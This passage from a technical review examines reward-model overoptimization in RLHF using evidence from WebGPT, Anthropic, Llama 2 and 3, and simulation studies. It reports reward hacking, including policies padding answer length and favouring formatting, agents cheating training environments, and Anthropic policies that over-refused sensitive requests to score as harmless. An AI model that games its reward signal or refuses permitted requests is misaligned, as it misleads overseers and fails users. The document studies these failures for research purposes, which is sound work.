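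In the synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak than best-of-n. WebGPT does not necessarily contradict this, because one trained policy could be before or past its peak. Nakano and colleagues suggest several explanations, most of them unrelated to exploitation. Best-of-64 uses more computation for each answer and gives the model many chances to find a useful website. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. Tuning the baseline imitation model alone closed much of the initial gap between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

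One of their explanations concerns overoptimization. Most of the comparisons came from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so the reward model may have been less reliable on answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Applying best-of-n to such a policy also gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this was partly because both methods optimize the same reward model, which reinforcement learning in particular can easily overoptimize. They add that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n fewer alternatives.

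These human tests of best-of-n stayed close to the starting model. Best-of-64 is only 3.2 nats away from it, so WebGPT could improve at every n tested and still follow the synthetic curve. The result confirms the early rise in quality but provides little evidence for or against the predicted fall.

Nakano and colleagues judged some experiments with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, to reduce the need for human labels. It predicted human preference well for best-of-n. They considered it a good predictor only when they were not using reinforcement learning to optimize against a reward model.

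### Splitting Anthropic's data

To study reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They trained the policy on scores from one, the train model, and also scored its responses with the other, the test model.

The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave higher average scores than the test model, so some of the policy's later gains came from errors specific to the train model. But the test model's score can lag behind without falling, so this divergence is weaker evidence than the decline that labelers saw in the summarization project.

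Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with all seven sizes of policy and preference model. Larger preference models were more robust. When a policy trained on a small preference model, the largest preference model eventually gave its responses poor scores. Policies of different sizes gave similar results when trained on the largest preference model. Both findings match the synthetic predictions, and they cover a far wider range of policy sizes than the two that Gao and colleagues compared.

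The test misses any error that both models share, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two may make correlated errors. Both halves of the data came from the same collection process, so responses that were rare in one half were also rare in the other. A heavily optimized policy can produce responses that neither model has learned to judge. Models of the same size also started from the same kind of pretrained language model, and Eisenstein and colleagues later found that shared pretraining makes reward models' errors more alike.

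Splitting the data is unlikely to reveal the kind of mistake shown in an example that Anthropic's researchers wrote by hand. A user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a detailed explanation with several errors, including the claim that there are only 270 electors. Anthropic's preference models scored the wrong explanation much higher. Models trained on different halves of the same data would probably both make this mistake, so a policy that learned to write such explanations would score higher on both.

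Some shared errors come from the labels. Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Preference models trained on either half of the data could learn this label–intent mismatch.

### Predicted and actual preferences at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues collected new human judgments during training. They saved the policy at several points, and crowdworkers chatted with two versions at once, choosing the more helpful response at each turn. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and compared these with the preference model's predictions.

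Under the Bradley–Terry formula, one point of preference-model score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. If a policy's score rises by 2 points during training, the preference model predicts a gain of 348 Elo points and an 88% win rate against the initial policy. But if crowdworkers prefer the trained policy only 76% of the time, the actual gain is 200 Elo points, equivalent to 1.15 points of preference-model score.

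In the runs, crowdworkers' ratings improved significantly but did not match the predictions. Bai and colleagues describe significant failures of robustness at much higher scores. On held-out pairs, preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons gave accurate probabilities, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. However, these tests used ordinary comparison data, while optimization moved the policy toward responses with unusually high scores.

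Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the apparent failure to distributional shift, a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it later encounters. A shift in the policy's responses would fit the synthetic account, but the prompts can shift too. A language model had written 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts available for Anthropic's main training runs, whereas crowdworkers wrote their own messages when they compared policies. A policy might improve less on the crowdworkers' messages even if it had not exploited the preference model.

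The mismatch therefore supports the prediction that proxy reward overstates improvement, but it does not show that overoptimization is the cause. Synthetic experiments avoid this ambiguity because researchers can compute proxy and gold scores for the same responses.

### Harmless answers that did not help

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, a failure that people could easily recognize. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while underoptimizing for helpfulness.

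They checked this by separating the two kinds of prompts. On prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior, the policy's scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, close to the limit of what the preference model had been trained on. On requests for help, its scores were well within the usual range, so there was probably still room to improve. The policy was therefore at different stages of the expected curve for the two kinds of prompts.

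The way Anthropic collected harmlessness data made this more likely. To explore the model's weaknesses fully, crowdworkers tried to provoke it and then selected the more harmful of two responses, which became the next turn of the conversation. But beyond the first turn, the data contained few examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request. The preference model could learn what to avoid without learning how a good assistant might explain the problem or persuade the user to change course.

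Refusing is also an easy way to score high on harmlessness, because the policy only has to recognize a sensitive request, whereas being helpful requires it to solve many different problems. Bai and colleagues partly corrected the imbalance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response to harmful requests.

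A synthetic testbed with one gold score cannot identify this kind of failure. Suppose harmlessness rises by 2 points and helpfulness falls by 0.5. If the gold score is their average, it rises by 0.75, and the change counts as an improvement. If the gold score gives helpfulness more weight, it may fall instead, but the drop does not show which quality got worse. Researchers would need a separate gold score for each quality, and they would still have to decide how much of one quality users should give up for the other.

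Splitting the comparison data would not necessarily reveal the problem either. If crowdworkers judged an unhelpful refusal to be the less harmful response, the labels in both halves reflected only part of what users wanted from an assistant.

InstructGPT had a milder version of this failure. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged like this partly because they had instructed labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general, even when the answer was fairly obvious.

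WebGPT's training created a similar risk. Its answers quoted web pages so that labelers could check the claims without doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues warn that this gives the model an incentive to select sources that labelers will find convincing, even if they do not represent the evidence fairly. A labeler who sees only the selected quotations may prefer a misleading answer, and quality measured by such judgments would keep rising as the answers became more one-sided.

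## Retraining the reward model between rounds

Retraining the reward model on the latest policy's responses should reduce overoptimization. The formula from the original synthetic experiment predicts that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold reward. Anthropic and Meta have described training assistants in rounds, and their reports give much stronger support to the general idea that retraining helps than to the formula.

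### Anthropic's weekly cycle

Bai and colleagues retrained their preference models because the models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of comparisons between responses good enough to earn such scores. They had crowdworkers talk to their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new preference models and policies on the combined data. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness.

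Although Anthropic called this "online" training, every new policy started again from the context-distilled model, and only the comparisons carried over between rounds. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so comparisons from one policy alone might have covered too narrow a range. To limit this problem, the researchers gave crowdworkers several policies at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

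Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online policies to policies trained without the new comparisons. But the online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so this was not a fair test of retraining. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two new runs with identical settings and equally large datasets. They trained one preference model on about 44,000 base comparisons, which crowdworkers had made while talking to the context-distilled model. They trained the other on a mixture of about 15,000 each of base comparisons, comparisons of responses selected by best-of-n (usually with n = 16), and comparisons from the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

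Comparisons of better responses therefore seem more useful than the same number of comparisons of the initial model's responses. The test does not isolate the effect of the online data, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, so the later labels may simply have been more accurate.

The final preference model, which learned from all three kinds of data, correctly predicted 74% of held-out base comparisons, 70% of the best-of-n ones and 67% of the online ones. Accuracy may have fallen because the newer pairs were more evenly matched, which would make even a perfect preference model less accurate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges pick the better of two responses 74% of the time if it leads by 1.05 points, and 67% of the time if it leads by 0.71. High-scoring responses were also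 rarer in the training data. Collecting more comparisons can make up for that shortage, but not for the difficulty of telling two good responses apart.

The decline casts doubt on the formula's assumption that each new reward model guides the latest policy as well as the first one guided the initial policy. If later rounds compare more similar responses, the same number of labels provides less information for training the reward model, and later rounds should improve quality less than earlier ones.

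Retraining also didn't make the preference model's scores fully trustworthy. The gap between its predictions and crowdworkers' ratings appeared in Anthropic's final online policies, after about five weeks of new comparisons. A significant part of the gap disappeared when Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead of single responses to held-out prompts. The controlled test can't show whether retraining narrowed the rest of the gap, because it compared only the crowdworkers' ratings.

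### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger effort at Meta. Annotators made a total of 1.4 million comparisons between responses, working in weekly batches. Like Anthropic, Meta worked in rounds because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses from a newer policy. The researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used them to build five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5.

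Up to V4, Meta relied on rejection sampling fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model generated several responses to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned both the next version and the smaller models on the responses that the reward model scored highest. After V4, Meta added PPO on top of the fine-tuned model.

The KL penalty in that stage had a coefficient of 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Touvron and colleagues found that it helped keep training stable and reduce reward hacking, meaning high reward-model scores with low scores from people. But the penalty was weak relative to the rewards, which Meta had rescaled to a standard deviation of about 1. If rewards of that size are normally distributed, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a KL divergence from the initial policy of 5,000 nats with the larger coefficient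 and 20,000 with the smaller one.

The length of the runs was probably a stronger restraint on exploitation. Meta ran each for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 in total, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. In Anthropic's split-data test, the two preference models began to disagree after about 150,000 samples. The models and data differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Meta stopped PPO around the point where exploitation might have started to show.

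### Meta's check for divergence

Meta used reward-model scores to choose the best candidates in each round and reserved human evaluation for major versions. The scores could have diverged from quality and led Meta to choose the wrong candidates, so Touvron and colleagues also scored the candidates with a more general reward model trained on open datasets. They had "not yet observed any such divergence" and suggested that the regular updates might be helping to prevent it.

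Meta gave no measurements with this statement, and the check was not very independent. Meta's own reward models had also learned partly from open datasets, so if those labels favored some superficial feature, both scores could have risen together. The general reward model may also have been inaccurate on Meta's conversations. Two public reward models predicted annotators' choices on Meta's helpfulness comparisons with accuracies of 52.8% and 53.8%, barely above chance, while Meta's helpfulness model reached 63.2%. The public models were small, and Meta's general one was presumably better, but a model with accuracy near chance is unlikely to reveal a gradual loss of quality. The check was also badly suited to finding label–intent mismatch, because human choices supplied most of the labels for both the general model and Meta's own.

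Other results in the same report do show a gap between the reward models and other judges, but its cause is uncertain. Meta's reward models gave Llama 2-Chat a higher win rate against ChatGPT than GPT-4 did, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time when GPT-4 judged. On a separate set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, people preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. Because the prompts differed, these figures aren't directly comparable. A reward model trained on Llama 2-Chat's responses may also favor their style from the first round on, whereas overoptimization would make the gap grow during training.

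A better safeguard was part of the annotation process. When a new version was ready, Meta sampled from both the new and the previous model in the next batch, so annotators compared the two without extra work. These fresh human choices on new prompts could expose an error that every reward model shared.

### Rhymes and forgetting

V3 learned only from the best responses sampled from V2. In informal checks, it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Touvron and colleagues treat this as forgetting, in which training on new material weakens a skill that the material rarely requires. They note that training for each version started from the base model, so V3 could inherit V2's skills only through V2's responses. For later versions, they added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance,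 but give no figures.

The formula for repeated rounds can't represent such a loss separately, because it describes a single gold reward as a function of distance. A policy that improved on most prompts but lost its ability to rhyme would just have a slightly lower average reward than it might have had. If few training prompts call for rhymes, a policy can lose this skill even when the reward model judges every poem correctly.

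Meta continued to train in rounds for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new annotations of responses from the latest models. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It trained the policy with DPO, mainly on the most recent batches, so that the training data resembled the policy's current outputs. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. As the models improved, Meta asked annotators for harder prompts.

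Early rounds produced data with too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies. Besides retraining the reward model, Meta used hand-written rules to remove or rebalance these examples. Reward-model error could have caused these habits, or annotators may have liked them, and Meta does not say which. More comparisons from the same annotators would probably reduce reward-model error but not the annotators' own preferences.

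One of Meta's filters for fine-tuning data may have let some reward-model errors through. Meta scored examples with both the reward model and a prompted Llama 3 model, and the two often disagreed. It kept an example if either score was high, because this rule found the largest share of the good examples in an internal test. The conservative ensembles in synthetic experiments do the opposite and penalize a response when their reward models disagree about it.

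### Simulated rounds with a gold model

Neither company published a curve of true quality for each round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi produced such curves using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a KL penalty of only 0.0001. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

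Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarting the policy from the supervised model each time gave the best results. With this design, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at large divergences.

Fresh comparisons helped even when the dataset did not grow. When Wolf and colleagues trained each proxy on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the fourth round still avoided the collapse, which agrees with Anthropic's controlled test. Some of the original improvement could still have come from having more data, since the fourth-round proxy had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Keeping all the data worked better than using only the latest comparisons, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, and Meta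 also kept all the data when training Llama 3's reward model.

Gains levelled off after about three rounds for most designs, and a little overoptimization remained after four. Average scores understated this overoptimization, because errors on a few high-scoring responses barely change an average but can steer the policy towards those responses. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which diverged again at large KL distances in every round.

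The researchers tried reusing old reward models as well as old comparisons. They averaged the scores of the proxies from all rounds, took the lowest score, or averaged the proxies' weights. With the smaller proxies, none of these methods did as well as training one new proxy on all the comparisons. With the larger ones, using the average score or the lowest score came close by the fourth round.

A reward model is stable under repeated retraining if a developer can train a policy on it, retrain the reward model on that policy's responses, and get the same reward model back. A theorem about models whose predictions alter their own future data guarantees that retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model must cause only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally does not satisfy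 this condition, so retraining could keep replacing old errors with new ones.

### Restarting or continuing

In the simulation, policies that restarted each round from the supervised model improved every round, while policies that continued from the previous round got worse, even with the same rule for choosing comparisons. The continuing policies overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves PPO few alternatives to reinforce.

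They also tried starting each round from a policy made by interpolating the weights of the previous round's initial and final policies. These policies improved steadily, especially with the larger proxy, but did not catch up with the restarted ones in four rounds. Interpolation also did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

Restarting may work poorly if the reward model has learned to correct the behavior of late policies but not to guide an early one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work by McKinney and colleagues, in which rewards learned during training sometimes failed to train a new policy from scratch. In the 2025 experiments, new policies generally trained well on rewards that had been repaired with a correction learned from feedback. But in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated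 when training continued for many more steps than were used during the repair. The experiments did not involve language models, but the same could happen if a developer retrains a reward model on moderately optimized responses and then runs PPO for much longer.

Anthropic and Meta both kept old comparisons, which should reduce the risk because the reward model is still trained on the mistakes of early policies. Anthropic also restarted every policy, and Meta fine-tuned from the base model in Llama 2's rounds and from pretrained checkpoints in Llama 3's. Both developers were therefore using a design close to the most robust one in the simulation years before the simulation was run.

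### Testing the logarithm

The derivation of βd log k assumes that each round continues from the end of the last, so that k short rounds add up to the distance d. A restarted policy covers the whole distance in one run, and earlier rounds can help it only by improving the reward model. In the earlier invented example, four rounds raised the gold reward at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4. For a restarted run to reach 7.4 at the same distance with the same α, retraining would have to lower β from 0.3 to about 0.12, and the derivation gives no reason to expect a drop of that size.

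Wolf and colleagues' continuing policies fit the assumption better, but their failure doesn't refute the formula outright. Each round ran for the full 6,000 steps, so the total distance could grow with the number of rounds, whereas the formula compares different numbers of rounds over the same distance. The formula also predicts that a round that goes too far lowers the gold reward. However, it predicts that every new round begins with a steep rise in that reward, which is unlikely for policies that have lost most of their variety. The assumption that α and β stay constant does not allow for such a loss.

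Meta's rejection sampling conflicts with another assumption, that distances measured in d add up across rounds. Suppose each version perfectly imitates the best of 30 responses from the previous one, and every reward model ranks responses the same way. Two rounds are then equivalent to choosing the best of 900 responses from the original model, and six rounds to choosing the best of 30⁶, or 729 million. One round covers 2.4 nats (d = 1.6) and six cover 19.4 nats (d = 4.4), less than half the d of 9.4 that addition would give. This is an idealized version of Llama 3's rounds, which typically used 10 to 30 samples per prompt but also involved DPO and other data.

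A direct test would hold the total distance fixed, vary the number of rounds, and measure true quality at the end. None of the studies from Anthropic, Meta or Wolf and colleagues did this. If the logarithm is right, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to true quality, 2.1 in the invented example. The plateau after three simulated rounds wouldn't be enough to decide whether the logarithm is right, even if the distances had been equal. The logarithm rises by 0.69 from one round to two, 0.41 from two to three, and 0.29 from three to four, so with noisy measurements it would be hard to distinguish from a curve that had stopped rising.

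*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a longer series, with 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after. Its developers tracked the model through human win rates, reward-model performance and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare their behavior. They report sustained improvements in engagement. This is some evidence that repeated rounds can keep helping, but a model's developers change much more than the reward model over 15 months. Engagement can also rise for reasons users would not endorse on reflection, so a steady increase does not rule out label–intent mismatch.

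The evidence supports the prediction that new comparisons from later policies improve the reward model. They did so both in Anthropic's test with people and in the simulation with a gold model. The predicted size of the gain is still untested, and the designs that worked best do not satisfy the assumptions behind that estimate.

### Corrections during a run

Some developers now correct the reward during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this for Xiaomi's models, which trained as agents on multi-step tasks. Before training, the developers had other agents look for ways to cheat in each training environment, and fixed the weaknesses those agents found. They expected the policy to discover further shortcuts as it changed, so they audited its work throughout the run and used the results to repair environments and restrict access.

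A grader that compares several attempts at the same task also set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero. This correction affects honest attempts too, because the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. In a hypothetical group with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each success is 0.5 above the average. If one success is confirmed as cheating and its reward is set to zero, the average drops to 0.25, which puts the honest success 0.75 above it and the cheating attempt 0.25 below.

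Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both the Flash and Pro models. Like retraining the reward model, the correction adapts to changes in the policy, but it does so during a round. But the percentage excludes any shortcuts that the grader missed, which would have kept their full reward.

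## Measurements of length and formatting

Length and formatting are the easiest kinds of reward-model exploitation to measure, because a program can count tokens, headers and bullet points without judging the answer's quality. It is harder to decide how much of the added length is exploitation, since people often prefer longer answers too.

### How a reward model comes to favor long answers

A slight imbalance toward longer responses in the comparison data is enough to make a reward model favor length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three public datasets. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in the human comparisons of WebGPT's answers, 59.6% of pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% of pairs in RLCD, in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model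 that could see only which of two WebGPT answers was longer would fit the labels best by scoring the longer one log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, higher.

The actual reward models relied on length much more than this imbalance suggests. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' confidence about each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the two scores stayed nearly equal, so the models had learned little from them. The confident predictions mostly favored the longer response, even when they were wrong. A small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response happened to be the preferred one, may therefore have influenced training disproportionately.

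Balancing the data helped only in some cases. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, however much they differed in length. For WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length but also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. For RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. The best result was on Stack Exchange, where the balanced reward model was still 61.9% accurate. A policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and won 57% of comparisons with a policy trained on the original reward model.

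In a footnote, Gao and colleagues say length was "a real issue" in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. This problem cannot be identified from their curves of gold reward against KL distance, because padding, invented facts and needless hedging can all lower the gold reward by the same amount.

Length can also distort the horizontal axis of such a curve. KL distance adds up over the tokens of a response, so a policy that doubles the length of its answers can appear to have moved twice as far, even if its divergence per token is the same.

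### Labelers who also preferred longer summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length from the start by using only Reddit posts whose reference summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the references. To estimate how much this helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, using the identity of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of their summary lengths. In effect, the model is

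log-odds(A preferred to B) = q_A − q_B + c · log(length of A / length of B)

where q is the quality of a policy and c is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero estimates how often labelers would choose A if both summaries were equally long.

Correcting for length lowered the preference for the trained policies' summaries over the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points. Labelers would still have preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

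The value of c comes from human choices, so this regression measures how much labelers liked length and can't show how much the reward model overvalued it. A separate test compared labelers with the reward model on edited summaries. Some labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and others then chose between the original and the edited version without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary shorter, labelers preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

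The appendix gives slightly different figures for edits that shortened a summary, with people preferring them 76.2% of the time and the reward model 66.0%. When edits made a summary longer, people preferred them 88.6% of the time and the reward model 89.2%. People therefore chose improvements about 12 points more often when they added length, perhaps because adding a missing fact usually helps more than cutting a phrase. The reward model's difference was about 23 points, so roughly half of its apparent preference for length matched people's choices and the other half was error.

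Ordinary comparisons would not have revealed this error. Between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time and the larger reward model 60.3% of the time. This looks like exaggeration, but random mistakes by labelers could account for it. The labelers agreed with one another on 70.8% of these pairs, which is what would happen if each of them independently made the right choice 82% of the time. If x is the share of pairs in which the longer summary is really the better one, then

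0.82x + 0.18(1 − x) = 0.569

and x is about 0.61. A reward model that had learned the labelers' preferences perfectly, without their random mistakes, would therefore choose the longer summary about as often as this one did.

A preference for longer summaries can be reasonable. Labelers rated the first three sentences of news articles at 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summaries at 5.54. The extracts were about 50% longer, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the same length as the references, so length accounted for about four fifths of the difference. The researchers read a sample of these judgments and found them reasonable. Longer summaries covered more of the article, and some of the references left out a key point.

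### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's gain in reward came from writing longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, grouped the answers from before and after training by length in 20-token bins, and compared the average rewards before and after within each bin. For WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82 points, but the average rise within bins was only 0.02, or 2% of the total. That share was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack Exchange, where the answers were already close to the length limit before training.

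The estimate that 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT was independent of length is uncertain. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 during training, and few groups of similar-length answers contained many from both before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the average answer grew only to 120 tokens, and 15% of the gain was independent of length.

The researchers then removed the reward model altogether and trained policies on the reward

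1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, an answer of 78 earns 0.5 and an answer of 312 earns nothing, whatever the text. The table gives each policy's win rate against the supervised model, with its average answer length in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
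| PPO on length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length did about as well as training on the learned reward. The judges were language models prompted to simulate human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may be biased toward length. But this bias cannot fully explain the result. For WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than PPO on length, yet the longest samples did little or no better than the supervised model's answers. PPO on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

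These results date from 2023 and come from small models and weak reward models, so we can infer little from them about how much current training depends on length. They are still a useful warning about evaluation, because a 58% win rate looked like evidence that the policy had learned people's preferences, but training with a reward based only on length produced almost the same win rate.

### Length penalties and length-controlled win rates

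To discourage long answers, Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, but this made training fail on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the penalty shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, and the resulting policy won 44% of comparisons with the unpenalized one. In later synthetic experiments, Rafailov and colleagues' correction for length did not prevent overoptimization.

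Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, had more success with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained it with GRPO, a method related to PPO that scores each response against others for the same prompt. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result for answers of equal length using a regression much like Stiennon and colleagues'.

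| Training method | Win rate against supervised model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.2% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| GRPO with settings tuned for length | 80.2% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with extracted rules | 83.3% | 77.0% |

The length penalty lowered the ordinary win rate by 5.6 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 1.7, so most of the advantage it removed came from length. Tuning the training settings to control length instead reduced mainly the length-controlled win rate. The best results came from Wang and Xiong's own method, which adds a reward for following rules that a language model extracted from the preference data. A response gets credit for a rule only if it is also concise, so some of the improvement may come from the conciseness requirement rather than the rules.

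### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

A developer who changes a reward model to correct such a bias usually has to train a policy before learning whether the change worked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested whether they could predict the result beforehand. The paper comes from the same group as the rent-seeking study and uses the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Its forecasting rule is

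change in a feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, Δr)

Here Δr is the new reward model's score for a response minus the old one's. The covariance is taken over the current policy's responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. The coefficient κ describes how far training moves the policy. The forecast change is relative to a policy that keeps training on the old reward model.

The rule also follows from the small-change argument that explains why reward grows with the square root of KL distance. Changing the reward model multiplies the probability of each response by roughly e^(κΔr), up to a constant. Responses whose scores rise most become more common, and so do all their other features.

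In a hypothetical example, a policy gives four answers with equal probability. A new reward model adds 0.1 points for each header and 0.4 points for the longest answer.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Headers | Δr |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 300 | 4 | 0.4 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 0.8 |

The average length is 250 tokens and the average Δr is 0.3. For answer A, the deviations from these averages are −150 and −0.3, and their product is 45. The products for B, C and D are 15, 5 and 75, so the covariance is 140/4, or 35. With κ = 1, the rule predicts that the average length will increase by 35 tokens. Reweighting the four answers exactly by e^Δr gives an increase of 36 tokens.

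The researchers compared this rule with a more intuitive one, which deletes a feature from each response, records how much the score falls, and forecasts from these drops alone. In the example, deleting headers lowers the score by 0.1 per header. Headers occur in the longer answers, so this method also predicts growth in length, but only of 20 tokens. It misses the rest because answer D's extra 0.4 points do not depend on any feature that the researchers can delete.

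For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained eight altered reward models. Each raised or lowered the rewards for headers and bold text, list markers and closing summaries, and some also raised the reward for lists of external resources. A ninth, the placebo, left all these rewards roughly as they were. They trained six starting policies against each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. Before the first run, they computed every forecast from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and fixed their analysis plan.

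With two of the altered reward models, 48% and 30% of answers reached the length limit, so the main analysis excluded both models, as planned. For the other six, the covariance rule correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its forecast was consistent across starting policies. It explained 82% of the standardized change in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the deletion method. Nearly all of this difference came from length, where the covariance rule explained 84% of the change and the deletion method 7%.

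The researchers predicted the directions in advance, but the 82% was easier to achieve because they fitted κ for each feature to the outcomes. In a stricter test, they kept these values of κ and replaced the original reward model with three better ones, trained on more comparisons or built on a different base model. The rule then explained 66% of the change.

### Edits that changed places during training

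Wang and colleagues also used the rule to forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward by putting the gap in place of a feature. They then ranked the six edits by predicted effect. The rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.94 from step 20 to step 30 and −0.77 from step 160 to step 200, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

The ranking of the edits by their observed effects also reversed, so a developer choosing between them after a 30-step trial would have made the same mistake. Neither equalizing the spread of the reward models' scores nor switching the training algorithm to GRPO prevented the reversal. But the three better reward models kept their order throughout.

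The cause is still uncertain. Policies moved furthest from their starting point when an edit lowered the reward for headers, and the number of headers eventually fell two to three times as much as predicted. This suggested that the extra movement was reducing quality. A later experiment tested this idea. Policies again moved further after a cut than after an equal increase, but gold reward did not fall correspondingly with the distance.

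Lowering the reward for headers also did not shorten the answers. Length increased relative to the placebo runs under all six edits in the main analysis, including the two that lowered this reward. Answers under the two excluded reward models ran to the length limit. Those models had also lowered the reward for headers, but they raised the reward for closing summaries at the same time. A developer who corrects one visible feature of the answers therefore needs to check the others.

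To make the forecast, a developer only needs to sample from the current policy and score the samples with both reward models. Developers could use it to predict whether a new reward model will lengthen answers, but the evidence for longer horizons is weaker, and all of it comes from one small policy.

### Length and formatting that the gold model also rewards

When Wang and colleagues switched to the three better reward models, answers became longer and more heavily formatted, gold reward rose, and the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank. Either the longer answers were better or the gold models also gave higher scores to that style.

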